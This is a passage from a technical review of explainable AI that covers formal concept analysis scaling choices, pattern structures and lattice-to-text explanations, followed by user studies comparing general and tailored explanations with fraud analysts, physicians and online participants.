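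Most of the rebuilding happens before the lattice is built, when an analyst turns measurements into yes/no attributes, a step FCA researchers call conceptual scaling. *Scaling Dimension* (Ganter, Hanika and Hirth, 2023) describes this step as an act of interpretation that depends on the analyst's subjective decisions and is "neither unambiguous nor automatic". Once the analyst has chosen the scales, the table of yes/no attributes can be filled in mechanically.

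Suppose the four patients have BMIs of 27 (P1), 34 (P2), 31 (P3) and 22 (P4). The table shows three standard ways to scale these numbers.

| Scale | Columns | Crosses for P1 | Concepts from BMI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | One for each value: = 22, = 27, = 31, = 34 | = 27 | 6 |
| Ordinal | One lower limit for each value: ≥ 22, ≥ 27, ≥ 31, ≥ 34 | ≥ 22, ≥ 27 | 4 |
| Interordinal | A lower and an upper limit for each value | ≥ 22, ≥ 27, ≤ 27, ≤ 31, ≤ 34 | 11 |

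With a nominal scale, no two of these patients share a BMI attribute, so BMI can never be part of a reason that covers two of them. An ordinal scale puts the patients in a chain from "at least 22" to "at least 34". An interordinal scale can express any range, such as "between 27 and 31", but it needs twice as many columns and produces many more concepts. The single column "high BMI" is an ordinal scale with only one limit.

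*Stepwise functional refoundation of relational concept analysis* (2023) notes that such scales use only whether values are equal or which is larger. The types of scale are therefore domain-independent, but the choice between them depends on the domain. Ganter and colleagues give the example of sizes recorded as "very small", "small", "large" and "very large". On a nominal scale, a very small object doesn't count as small, which may not be what the analyst wants. A scale with limits such as "at most large" fixes this but leaves out objects whose size nobody recorded because it was unremarkable. Medical records have similar gaps, since physicians tend to order a test only when they suspect something.

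The type of scale can change a decision even when no threshold moves. Kwuida and Ignatov used nominal scales for their eight credit applicants, so "low salary" and "average salary" had nothing in common. Souissi and colleagues also work with nominal data. Suppose an analyst gives Kwuida and Ignatov's salary column an interordinal scale, with attributes such as "at most average", and leaves the other columns alone. The hypotheses for the eight applicants change, and so do the results for two of the four new ones:

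| New applicant | Nominal salary scale | Interordinal salary scale |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, young, specialist education, high salary | Positive | Positive |
| Woman, old, higher education, average salary | Undetermined | Contradictory |
| Man, middle-aged, secondary education, low salary | Negative | Negative |
| Man, old, secondary education, high salary | Contradictory | Positive |

The older woman previously had no reasons for or against her. Now "higher education, at least average salary" counts for her and "old, at most average salary" counts against her. The older man previously had "secondary education" against him. Both rejected applicants with secondary education also earned an average salary or less, so the hypothesis now includes that limit and no longer applies to him, because he earns more. The applicants, the original decisions and the rule for forming hypotheses stayed the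 same.

### A higher cutoff for BMI

In the original four-patient table, P1, P2 and P3 had a high BMI. Any cutoff above 22 and up to 27 gives that result, including 23, which the diabetes ontology of Sangroya and colleagues uses, and 25, the usual cutoff for overweight. A cutoff of 30, the usual one for obesity, removes P1's cross for high BMI.

| Patient | High glucose | BMI of 30 or more | Over 40 |
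|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | × | | |
| P2 | × | × | × |
| P3 | | × | × |
| P4 | | | × |

The six concepts become five:

| Extent | Intent |
|---|---|
| P1, P2, P3, P4 | (none) |
| P2, P3, P4 | Over 40 |
| P1, P2 | High glucose |
| P2, P3 | High BMI, over 40 |
| P2 | High glucose, high BMI, over 40 |

High glucose no longer implies a high BMI, because P1 has high glucose without a high BMI. A high BMI now implies being over 40, since both patients with a high BMI are over 40. The classifier still labels P1 and P2 diabetic and P3 and P4 not diabetic, but P1 and P2 now share only high glucose. Neither P3 nor P4 has high glucose, so the minimal reason for the diabetic class shrinks from "high glucose, high BMI" to "high glucose".

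The lattice leaves a new patient with high glucose and a BMI of 24 undetermined when the BMI cutoff is 25, but puts her in the diabetic class when the cutoff is 30. Her row is the same in both tables because her BMI is below both cutoffs, and only P1's row changed.

The team can't tell from the four rows which reason describes the classifier more accurately. They would have to query the classifier, for example on P1's record with the BMI lowered to 22. If the label stays "diabetic", BMI was not necessary for P1, and the longer reason was misleading.

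When the classifier is a decision tree, the cutoffs can come from the tree's tests. *Conceptual Views on Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2023) uses lattices to study such classifiers, and Ganter and colleagues describe one of its views, in which the attributes are the conditions the tree tests. If a tree splits patients at a BMI of 28.5, the cutoff is 28.5. This rule needs no expert and works on any table, so it transfers better than a list of medical ranges, but a neural network has no such tests to take cutoffs from.

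### Comparing descriptions directly

Pattern structures keep each object's full description, which may be a set of ranges, a sequence or a graph, instead of converting it to a yes/no table. The analyst supplies an operation that takes two descriptions and returns what they have in common. According to Galasso, all descriptions must be of one type, and the operation must return their similarity as a description of that same type. Ordinary FCA is the case where the descriptions are sets of attributes and the similarity is their overlap.

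For numbers, Kaytoue, Kuznetsov and Napoli (2011), in *Revisiting Numerical Pattern Mining with Formal Concept Analysis*, use the smallest range that covers both:

$$[a,b]\sqcap[c,d]=[\min(a,c),\,\max(b,d)]$$

A pattern structure treats a single measurement as a range of zero width, so BMIs of 27 and 34 have the range "27 to 34" in common. A column with *w* different values has *w*(*w* + 1)/2 possible ranges. The example by Kaytoue and colleagues has five objects and three columns, with three, three and four different values, which makes 6 × 6 × 10 = 360 combinations of ranges. An interordinal scale turns the same data into 20 columns and 31,487 sets of attributes, because it counts "at most 5" and "at most 5, at most 6" as different sets even though they mean the same thing. The formal concepts from the two methods correspond one to one, so for numbers a pattern structure saves computation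 without changing the reasons.

The same operation has already moved between fields. *Knowledge extraction, modeling and formalization* (2018) uses it in a study of EEG recordings and traces it to earlier work on gene expression. *Formal concept analysis for evaluating intrinsic dimension of a natural language* (2023) applies it to language.

To see what it does to the diabetes example, suppose the four patients have these measurements:

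| Patient | Glucose | BMI | Age | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 150 | 27 | 35 | Diabetic |
| P2 | 160 | 34 | 52 | Diabetic |
| P3 | 100 | 31 | 47 | Not diabetic |
| P4 | 95 | 22 | 61 | Not diabetic |

P1 and P2 both have glucose from 150 to 160, BMI from 27 to 34 and age from 35 to 52. Neither P3 nor P4 fits all three ranges, so the ranges together are a reason for the diabetic class. P3 and P4 both have glucose from 95 to 100, BMI from 22 to 31 and age from 47 to 61, and neither diabetic patient fits all three of these ranges. The negative class therefore also gets a reason, which it lacked in the yes/no table, without anyone having to choose a cutoff.

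But a new patient with a glucose of 170 falls outside the diabetic range of 150 to 160, although her glucose is higher than that of either diabetic patient. The operation excludes her because it has no information that more glucose is worse. An analyst who knows this can keep only the lower limit, so that P1 and P2 share "glucose of at least 150". For income in a credit file, the analyst would have to keep the upper limit instead, since low income is the reason for refusing a loan. The analyst has to make this choice for each column, much like the choice between an ordinal and an interordinal scale.

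Galasso illustrates pattern structures with another operation on ranges, their overlap:

$$[a,b]\sqcap[c,d]=[\max(a,c),\,\min(b,d)]$$

This suits ranges of acceptable values. If one patient tolerates 10 to 30 milligrams of a drug and another 20 to 50, both tolerate 20 to 30. It is nearly useless for single measurements, because BMIs of 27 and 34 don't overlap. Both operations meet the mathematical conditions, so choosing between them requires knowing what the ranges mean.

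An analyst has even more to decide when the data are sequences or graphs. *On mining complex sequential data by means of FCA and pattern structures* (2015) compares patients' histories by their common subsequences, and keeps only the longest ones to save work. The idea comes from earlier pattern structures for graphs, which compare molecules or networks by the parts they share. Suppose one patient went from a clinic to surgery, and another went from a clinic to a hospital ward and then to surgery. The analyst has to decide whether "clinic, surgery" is common to both, which may depend on whether the ward stay matters medically.

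### Sentences for any lattice

People still have to read a correct lattice. *Automatic Textual Explanations of Concept Lattices* (Hirth, Horn and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that generates sentences explaining a lattice from any field. The program looks for groups of elements whose concepts form one of five standard patterns, then inserts the elements' names into a template for that pattern.

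| Pattern | Content of the sentence |
|---|---|
| Nominal | Each element has a property that the others lack |
| Ordinal | The elements form a ranking, and each has all the properties of those after it |
| Interordinal | The elements form a line, and each stretch of it shares its own set of properties |
| Contranominal | Each combination of the elements shares its own set of properties |
| Crown | The elements form a closed circle, and neighbours share properties |

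Hirth and colleagues tried this on a table of 56 meals and 37 spices and food categories, which has 531 concepts. The program found more than 10,000 patterns, far too many to read. It then selected patterns one at a time, each time taking the one that covered the most remaining concepts. About 100 patterns covered the whole lattice, and the first ten covered 195 concepts. All ten were contranominal, because that pattern contains the most concepts for its size. A reader would therefore get the same sentence ten times with different spices. When the program adjusted for pattern size, it chose a better mix, but the first ten covered only 125 concepts.

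The sentences accurately describe patterns in the table. But according to one of them, every combination of thyme, sweet paprika, oregano, caraway and black pepper has a unique set of "properties" in common. A cook might take these to be flavours, but they are presumably meals, because the table records only which ingredients go with which meals. A sentence written for cooks would mention dishes that use the spices together.

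The same problem arises with the four patients. P2 has all the attributes of P3, who has all those of P4, so the program could report a ranking of P2, P3 and P4. A physician couldn't tell from that sentence whether the ranking reflects how ill the patients are. The sentence also wouldn't explain a classification, because the templates describe how elements relate to one another and don't include a class.

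Hirth and colleagues recommend developing wording for particular domains and leave a user study to future work. Gutierrez and colleagues work on the related problem of naming concepts, which FCA software often labels with codes such as "CPizzer36". They ask a language model to suggest names and control which information it sees, such as a concept's attributes, its objects or its neighbours in the lattice. On a small pizzeria dataset, the suggested names changed with the information supplied, and Gutierrez and colleagues want domain experts to validate them.

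Naming concepts is difficult partly because FCA treats all attributes alike. For ingredients that are vegan and available in summer, Gutierrez and colleagues think the name should come from "vegan" because the season is incidental, though a cook planning a summer menu could reasonably disagree. Names also go out of date when the table changes. An expert who named the concept of P1 and P2 "overweight with high glucose" would have to rename it after the cutoff moved to 30.

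### A fair test of transfer

To find out how much a lattice method loses by staying general, researchers could test it in the following way:

1. Choose several development tasks from different fields, and use them to fix every setting, including the type of scale, the rule for cutoffs, the size of the neighbourhood and the limits on the number of reasons.
2. Record the settings, then choose new tasks from fields that weren't used in development.
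3. Train a classifier on each new task and run the lattice method on it with the settings unchanged.
4. Have experts in each field build a tailored explainer for the same classifier, and log their hours.
5. Compare the two explainers on cases that neither has used before.

The settings have to be rules that make sense for any table, such as "cut each column at its median" rather than "cut BMI at 25." A third version of the lattice method, retuned for each new task, would show how much of any shortfall comes from the fixed settings and how much from the method itself.

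The researchers should report fidelity as the main result, compare it with a baseline, and report undetermined and contradictory cases separately. If a bank's classifier approves 90% of applicants, a surrogate that always predicts approval has a fidelity of 90% and explains nothing. The researchers should also report how many conditions a typical reason has and how many reasons a reader gets per case, since a method can raise its fidelity by listing dozens of narrow reasons.

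Expert hours should include the time spent on cutoffs, similarity operations and names for both the general and the tailored method. If a tailored explainer uses an existing ontology, the hours spent building it should be listed separately, because a field without an ontology would have to build one. Suppose the tailored explainer reaches 92% fidelity after 60 hours of a cardiologist's time, and the general one reaches 88% after two hours. A hospital that will use its classifier for years may prefer the tailored explainer, while a team comparing 20 trial classifiers may prefer the general one.

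Published evaluations of lattice explainers cover only parts of this design. For example, Radja and colleagues and the Guided-LIME paper both used several datasets, but neither included a tailored competitor. No complete test of a lattice explainer seems to have been published, though one could easily have gone unnoticed. Mwafise describes research on ordered structures as scattered across several disciplines with inconsistent terminology.

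New tasks also need to be chosen with care, because a designer may already know which settings work on animal data, which Kwuida and Ignatov, Venkatsubramaniam and Baruah, and Souissi and colleagues all used. Three or four new tasks would be too few, because a method can work on tables with meaningful yes/no columns and fail on measurements. If results were reported separately for 20 or more tasks, a reader could see which kinds of task the fixed settings suit.

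## Do people understand and decide better with tailored explanations?

A hospital that spends 60 hours of a cardiologist's time on a tailored explainer presumably wants its physicians to make better decisions. But a physician may misread a faithful explanation, ignore it or have no use for it, so high fidelity doesn't guarantee better decisions. Testing whether decisions improve requires studies with people, and the results depend a good deal on what the researchers measure.

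### Four measures of usefulness

| Measure | What the participant does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output | Guesses what the classifier will return for a case | Few jobs involve this task |
| Correct decisions | Does a real task with the classifier's help | Requires experts and cases with known answers |
| Appropriate reliance | Accepts good advice and rejects bad advice | Requires enough cases where the classifier is wrong |
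| Satisfaction | Rates how clear, useful or trustworthy an explanation is | People can like an explanation that doesn't help them |

*Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 studies of explanations with users and found that many used questionnaires about trust, satisfaction and how understandable an explanation seemed. The studies most often examined general-purpose methods, with SHAP in 33 studies and LIME in 30. Domain experts took part in 29 studies and non-experts in 33, while the other 17 included both technical and non-technical users.

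An invented example shows how users' satisfaction with explanations can be a misleading measure of whether they decide better. A classifier gives the right label for 80 of 100 patients. Without explanations, a physician accepts 75 of the right labels and rejects 15 of the 20 wrong ones, so she is right about 90 patients. With persuasive explanations, she accepts 79 of the right labels but rejects only two of the wrong ones, so she is right about 81. She now accepts the classifier's label 97 times instead of 80 and would probably report more trust in it, even though she makes nine more mistakes.

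Testing whether people can predict a model's output can also be a misleading way to judge explanations. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which neither this measure nor participants' ratings predicted how much the explanations helped with a real task.

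Even studies that use similar measures often disagree. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found evidence both for and against automation bias, the habit of accepting a system's advice over one's own judgement. Counterfactuals, which show what would have changed the prediction, increased trust in some studies but only added mental work in others. The survey attributes these disagreements to tasks that were poorly described or lacked a realistic context, and to too few tests with the intended users.

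### Fraud analysts and their usual work

Two experiments at the same company show how much the set-up matters. An online merchant uses a random forest to give each purchase a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. The system approves purchases that score under 500 and declines those above 617, and human analysts review the rest.

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021) tested three professional fraud analysts on real purchases, with and without explanations. The analysts were faster but much less accurate when they saw the model's score as well as the purchase data. Adding explanations from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for tree-based models, recovered much of the lost accuracy. This looked like good evidence that general-purpose explanations help in real work.

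Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts and explanation methods, but made it more like the analysts' job:

- Fraud made up 15% of the purchases, as it does in the real review queue. The earlier study had raised the share to 50%.
- Analysts could pass a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague, as they normally can.
- Each condition had 500 purchases, up from 200 or 300.
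- Two new conditions showed fake explanations. One listed features at random, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.
- The main measure of correctness was money lost instead of accuracy.

The last change matters because mistakes have different costs. Amarasinghe and colleagues calculated the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions would lose:

$$\text{regret}=\frac{\sum_{\text{legitimate, declined}}(\beta+\delta\lambda)\,v_i+\sum_{\text{fraudulent, approved}}\alpha\,v_i}{\sum_{\text{legitimate}}(1+\lambda)\,v_i}$$

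Here *v<sub>i</sub>* is the value of a purchase, and λ = 3 is the customer's expected future spending as a multiple of it. Declining a legitimate purchase loses the sale with probability β = 0.5 and the customer with probability δ = 0.1. Approving a fraud costs α = 3 times the purchase. Declining a legitimate $100 purchase therefore costs $80 on average, and approving a fraudulent one costs $300. Suppose an analyst reviews ten $100 purchases, two of them fraudulent. If her only errors are declining two legitimate ones, her accuracy is 80% and the regret is 5%. Approving both frauds instead leaves her accuracy at 80% but raises the regret to about 19%.

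| Shown with the purchase data | Regret | Average time | Accuracy | Passed to a senior | "Sure" of decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 5.9% | 12% |
| Score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 2.2% | 24% |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 3.2% | 27% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 2.8% | 33% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 2.6% | 36% |
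| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 1.2% | – |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 1.6% | – |

The score made the analysts faster and more accurate, partly because they passed on fewer purchases, and each one passed on added ten minutes to the total time. The real explanations did not significantly improve regret or accuracy over the score alone, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts down. The fake explanations led to similar decisions.

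LIME had the highest accuracy, confidence and regret in the table, although the differences in accuracy and regret from the score alone were not significant. Accuracy is a poor guide here because an analyst who approved every purchase would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition.

The analysts rated the information as much worse when the explanation was fake, so they could tell a sensible explanation from a silly one. But this ability had no visible effect on their decisions.

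Amarasinghe and colleagues made several changes at once, so it is hard to know which one reversed the earlier result. The analysts also went through the conditions in a fixed order, starting with the data alone and ending with the fake explanations. Some of the gain in speed from the score may therefore have come from practice, and the researchers suspect that the analysts learned to ignore the explanations. The results may not apply to other analysts, since only three took part, though these three were the merchant's entire fraud staff. They also had little time with each kind of explanation and didn't get the feedback on their mistakes that they would get at work.

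Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that researchers should design explanation methods for particular uses, but their experiment doesn't show that this would work because it didn't compare tailored explanations with general ones. The analysts suggested showing whether the highlighted features agreed with their team's past decisions and how accurate earlier explanations had been. One also asked for all the important information in a single window, to avoid scrolling. Only the first of these suggestions requires knowledge about fraud, and a better screen layout might help as much as a better explanation method.

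### Physicians and arguments for a diagnosis

Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing tailored explanations in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*. Eight physicians from two German hospitals read reports on ten real patients who had briefly lost consciousness. The possible diagnoses were an epileptic seizure, fainting (syncope) and a psychogenic seizure, which looks like epilepsy but has a psychological cause. A Bayesian network that modelled how risk factors lead to diseases and diseases to symptoms also made a diagnosis.

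For each patient, the physicians first gave and explained their own diagnosis. They then rated three kinds of argument for the network's diagnosis, written with fixed sentence templates:

- An attribution argument gives two features that support the diagnosis.
- A counterfactual argument gives, for each of the other two diagnoses, two changes that would have made it the most likely one.
- An exclusion argument gives two features that count against each of the other diagnoses.

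The physicians gave the attribution arguments the best ratings overall, and found them clearly easier to understand and more plausible than the other two kinds. They preferred them even to the exclusion argument, which was the most closely modelled on how physicians list possible diagnoses and rule them out. They rated the completeness of all three as moderate at best.

Most of the physicians would not use any of the three to explain a case to a colleague. In interviews, they said this was mainly because they had no information about how reliable the explanations and predictions were, and because the templates were the same for every patient. They felt that an explanation should depend on how complex or ambiguous the case is.

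The physicians' own explanations help show what the templates lacked. They most often called the case typical of its diagnosis, and next most often ruled out other diagnoses. They also often combined patterns; one wrote, in effect, that the history and the seizure were typical and that nothing pointed to another diagnosis. None of the templates can express that a case is typical, which depends on how the symptoms fit together rather than on any two of them.

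The physicians may have preferred the attribution argument only because it was shorter. It was one sentence with two features, while the others had two sentences and up to four features. The attribution arguments were also partly tailored. LIME chose the features, but the researchers replaced any feature that was not on the experts' list for that diagnosis with a less important one that was. For both reasons, the result does not show that general explanations beat tailored ones. The replacements probably made the arguments more plausible, but they also made them less faithful. If the network had relied on something medically odd, the replacement would have hidden it.

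The study also does not show whether any of the arguments would improve a diagnosis. The physicians had already chosen their diagnoses, and in eight of the ten cases they had all chosen correctly, so there was little to improve. Ziadeh and Knoche report that domain experts depend less on explanations of single predictions because they can judge a case from the raw data. They care more about how a model works overall, which fits the physicians' request for information about reliability.

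### Learning a second task from the first

In *Transferable XAI*, Wang, Zhang and Lim study people who understand one AI system and then encounter a related one. They use "domain" to mean something narrower than a field of application, so predicting diabetes and predicting heart disease count as two domains even if one neural network does both from the same patient data. They call explanations "domain-independent" when each domain has its own separate explanation, not when one framework works unchanged in both.

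The explanations come from a linear surrogate. Each attribute has a factor *w<sub>r</sub>*, which is multiplied by the attribute's difference from its average. Adding the results to the average prediction gives the explainer's output:

$$\tilde y=\bar y+\sum_r w_r\,(x_r-\bar x_r)$$

Instead of having people learn a second list of factors, the researchers show how to get it from the first. If the task changes but the attributes stay the same, each factor has a scale κ<sub>r</sub>:

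$$w_r^{\text{second}}=\kappa_r\,w_r^{\text{first}}$$

For example, one network predicts the concentrations of fine particles in the air (up to 2.5 micrometres across) and of a wider range of particles (up to 10 micrometres). The factor for sulphur dioxide is 0.3 for the fine particles and the scale is 1.1, so the factor for the wider range is 0.3 × 1.1 = 0.33. If sulphur dioxide is 10 units above average, it adds 3 units to the fine-particle prediction and 3.3 to the other. Training pushes the scales towards 1 so that people can use most factors unchanged.

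If the task stays the same but the attributes change, a matrix *M* converts the new attribute values into the old ones. Its transpose, *M*<sup>T</sup>, converts the old factors into the new ones:

$$\mathbf{x}^{\text{first}}=M\,\mathbf{x}^{\text{second}}\;\Rightarrow\;\mathbf{w}^{\text{second}}=M^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{w}^{\text{first}}$$

The values here are differences from the average. In one case, the second version uses temperature instead of air pressure. Each degree above average corresponds to 0.7 units less pressure. The factor for pressure is −1.8, so the factor for temperature is −1.8 × −0.7 = 1.26, or about 1.3.

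Wang and colleagues tested each kind of transfer on air pollution and on health risks. In the health version of the first experiment, the tasks were diabetes and heart disease. In the second, one set of attributes included BMI and high blood pressure, and the other had weight and height in their place. Everyone saw explanations for the first domain. For the second, each participant was in one of four groups:

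1. No explanation.
2. The factors from the first domain.
3. The second domain's own factors, without any link to the first.
4. The first domain's factors together with the scales or the matrix.

The attributes experiment left out the second group because the old explanation would have revealed values that participants weren't supposed to have. The experiments had 400 and 222 online participants. For each of 20 cases, participants estimated the explainer's and the network's outputs from the attribute values, revised their estimate for the network after seeing any explanation they were given, and saw the correct answers. Afterwards, they tried to recall the factors and how the two domains were related.

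The table shows the *F* value, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. The *p*-value in brackets is the probability of an *F* at least that large if the type of explanation made no difference. An asterisk marks *p*-values below the usual cutoff of 0.05 but above the researchers' stricter cutoffs (0.0205 for tasks and 0.0114 for attributes). They set stricter cutoffs because they made 70 comparisons in each experiment.

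| Measure | New task: air | New task: health | New attributes: air | New attributes: health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the explainer's output | 5.4 (0.0016) | 2.5 (not significant) | 4.2 (0.0193)* | 3.4 (0.0379)* |
| Using the right domain's explanation | 3.9 (0.0108) | 3.1 (0.0304)* | 2.7 (not significant) | 0.8 (not significant) |
| Recalling the second domain's factors | 6.0 (<0.0001) | 14.4 (<0.0001) | 4.9 (0.0105) | 14.0 (<0.0001) |
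| Recalling how the domains are related | 15.9 (<0.0001) | 11 (<0.0001) | 4.8 (0.0106) | 4.4 (0.0148)* |
| Rating the help with the second domain | 4.7 (0.0036) | 1.4 (not significant) | 2.6 (not significant) | 1.4 (not significant) |

Wang and colleagues conclude that transferable explanations helped people most in understanding the second domain. The evidence is strongest for memory, as expected, since the fourth group had seen the relationships on screen and the others had to work them out. For predicting the explainer's output, the effect depended on whether the case came from the first or second domain, and this interaction met the stricter cutoff in three of the four tests.

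*F* and *p* don't show how large a benefit is or which groups differed, so a large *F* may come mainly from the group without an explanation. Comparing the transferable explanations with the separate ones is more useful. In the health version of the attributes experiment, the transferable explanations were no better than the separate ones for predicting the explainer's output in the second domain or recalling its factors.

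A participant could also match the explainer perfectly and still be wrong about the network, because the explainers only approximated the network's predictions. In the first experiment, they accounted for about 72% to 74% of the variation in its health predictions and 88% to 89% of the variation in its air pollution predictions. But expressing the second explanation in terms of the first barely reduced fidelity.

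The method has several other limits:

- It requires linear explanations, so it can't express that a BMI is risky when it is either very low or very high.
- The participants predicted numbers, such as a particle concentration or a percentage risk, whereas many classifiers' users need to judge a yes-or-no decision.
- The explanations take more effort to read. In a smaller study with students, six of the 11 who used the matrix found the relationships clear, but a nursing student and a public administration student did not understand it.
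- The participants earned bonuses for correct answers, and Wang and colleagues expect the method to help less in ordinary use, when people make less effort.
- The two domains have to be closely related. Knowing how a model prices houses would not help anyone understand a diagnosis.

In one example, high blood sugar has an effect on heart disease risk that is about a fifth as large as its effect on diabetes risk, and in the opposite direction. Physicians know that diabetes is a risk factor for heart disease, so they would probably question this. The online participants didn't need medical knowledge to multiply the factor by its scale, so the experiment can't show how experts would react.

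The experiment tests whether explaining the link between two tasks helps people. It does not test the effect of using a field's own vocabulary, because the attribute names were the same in every group. Since people tend to carry over the factors they already know, the experiment suggests that a team using one form of explanation for both diabetes and heart disease should point out which factors change.

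### Separating tailoring from everything else

None of these experiments compares general and tailored explanations that differ only in tailoring. Amarasinghe and colleagues had no tailored condition, Liedeker and colleagues varied the length along with the type of argument, and Wang and colleagues varied what the screen showed about the relationship between domains.

The way an explanation is presented can affect the result of a comparison. Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation User Interfaces*, distinguish between generating an explanation and presenting it to a user. If one group gets SHAP values in a crowded bar chart and another gets medical concepts in two clear sentences, the second group may do better because its explanation is easier to read. Both groups also need to use the same classifier. A concept bottleneck model can be less accurate than an ordinary network,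 so comparing the two would mix the effect of the explanation with that of differences in accuracy.

Some studies also lack the right comparison group. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise an earlier experiment in which five anaesthetists judged the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery. The anaesthetists did better with a system that showed predictions and SHAP explanations than with their own knowledge alone. But no condition showed the predictions without the explanations, so the predictions may have accounted for the whole improvement.

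A cleaner test would change only the vocabulary. Aarav, the patient from the diabetes example, has a BMI of 23.2. Suppose the classifier's prediction and the contribution of each feature stay the same for every group of physicians:

| Group | Explanation of Aarav's BMI |
|---|---|
| Prediction only | None |
| General | "BMI 23.2, in the lowest fifth of patients: slightly raised the predicted risk" |
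| Tailored | "BMI 23.2, just above the normal range: slightly raised the predicted risk" |
| Placebo | "BMI 23.2, a ratio of weight to height: slightly raised the predicted risk" |

The placebo uses medical language but adds nothing physicians don't already know. If it worked as well as the tailored version, the benefit would probably come from the medical tone rather than the normal range. The test should include enough patients the classifier gets wrong to show whether the tailored wording makes physicians too trusting.

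Such a study would also need to be fairly large. By a standard calculation, detecting a rise in correct decisions from 80% to 85% requires about 900 decisions per group, and more if each physician makes many of them. The fraud experiment had 500 purchases per condition, so it could easily have missed an improvement of that size.

Expert-alignment scores such as FIX and T-FIX don't measure whether experts decide better with an explanation, so they can't replace a test with people. Widmer and colleagues tested their concept lists with people, but didn't compare them with LIME or SHAP attributions.

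Researchers have mostly tested the lattice methods on technical measures such as accuracy, which don't show whether a physician or zoologist would make better decisions with the rules. Hirth and colleagues left a user study of their lattice sentences to future work.

A study of lattice explanations could start with two features that a bar chart of weights lacks. A lattice can return "undetermined", which a physician might take as a warning to examine the patient more closely, or might ignore. It also gives combinations of attributes as reasons, and a physician who reads "high glucose, high BMI" may wrongly assume that the classifier used both. Researchers could test this by asking the physician what the classifier would predict if the patient's BMI were normal, and then running the classifier to check the answer.
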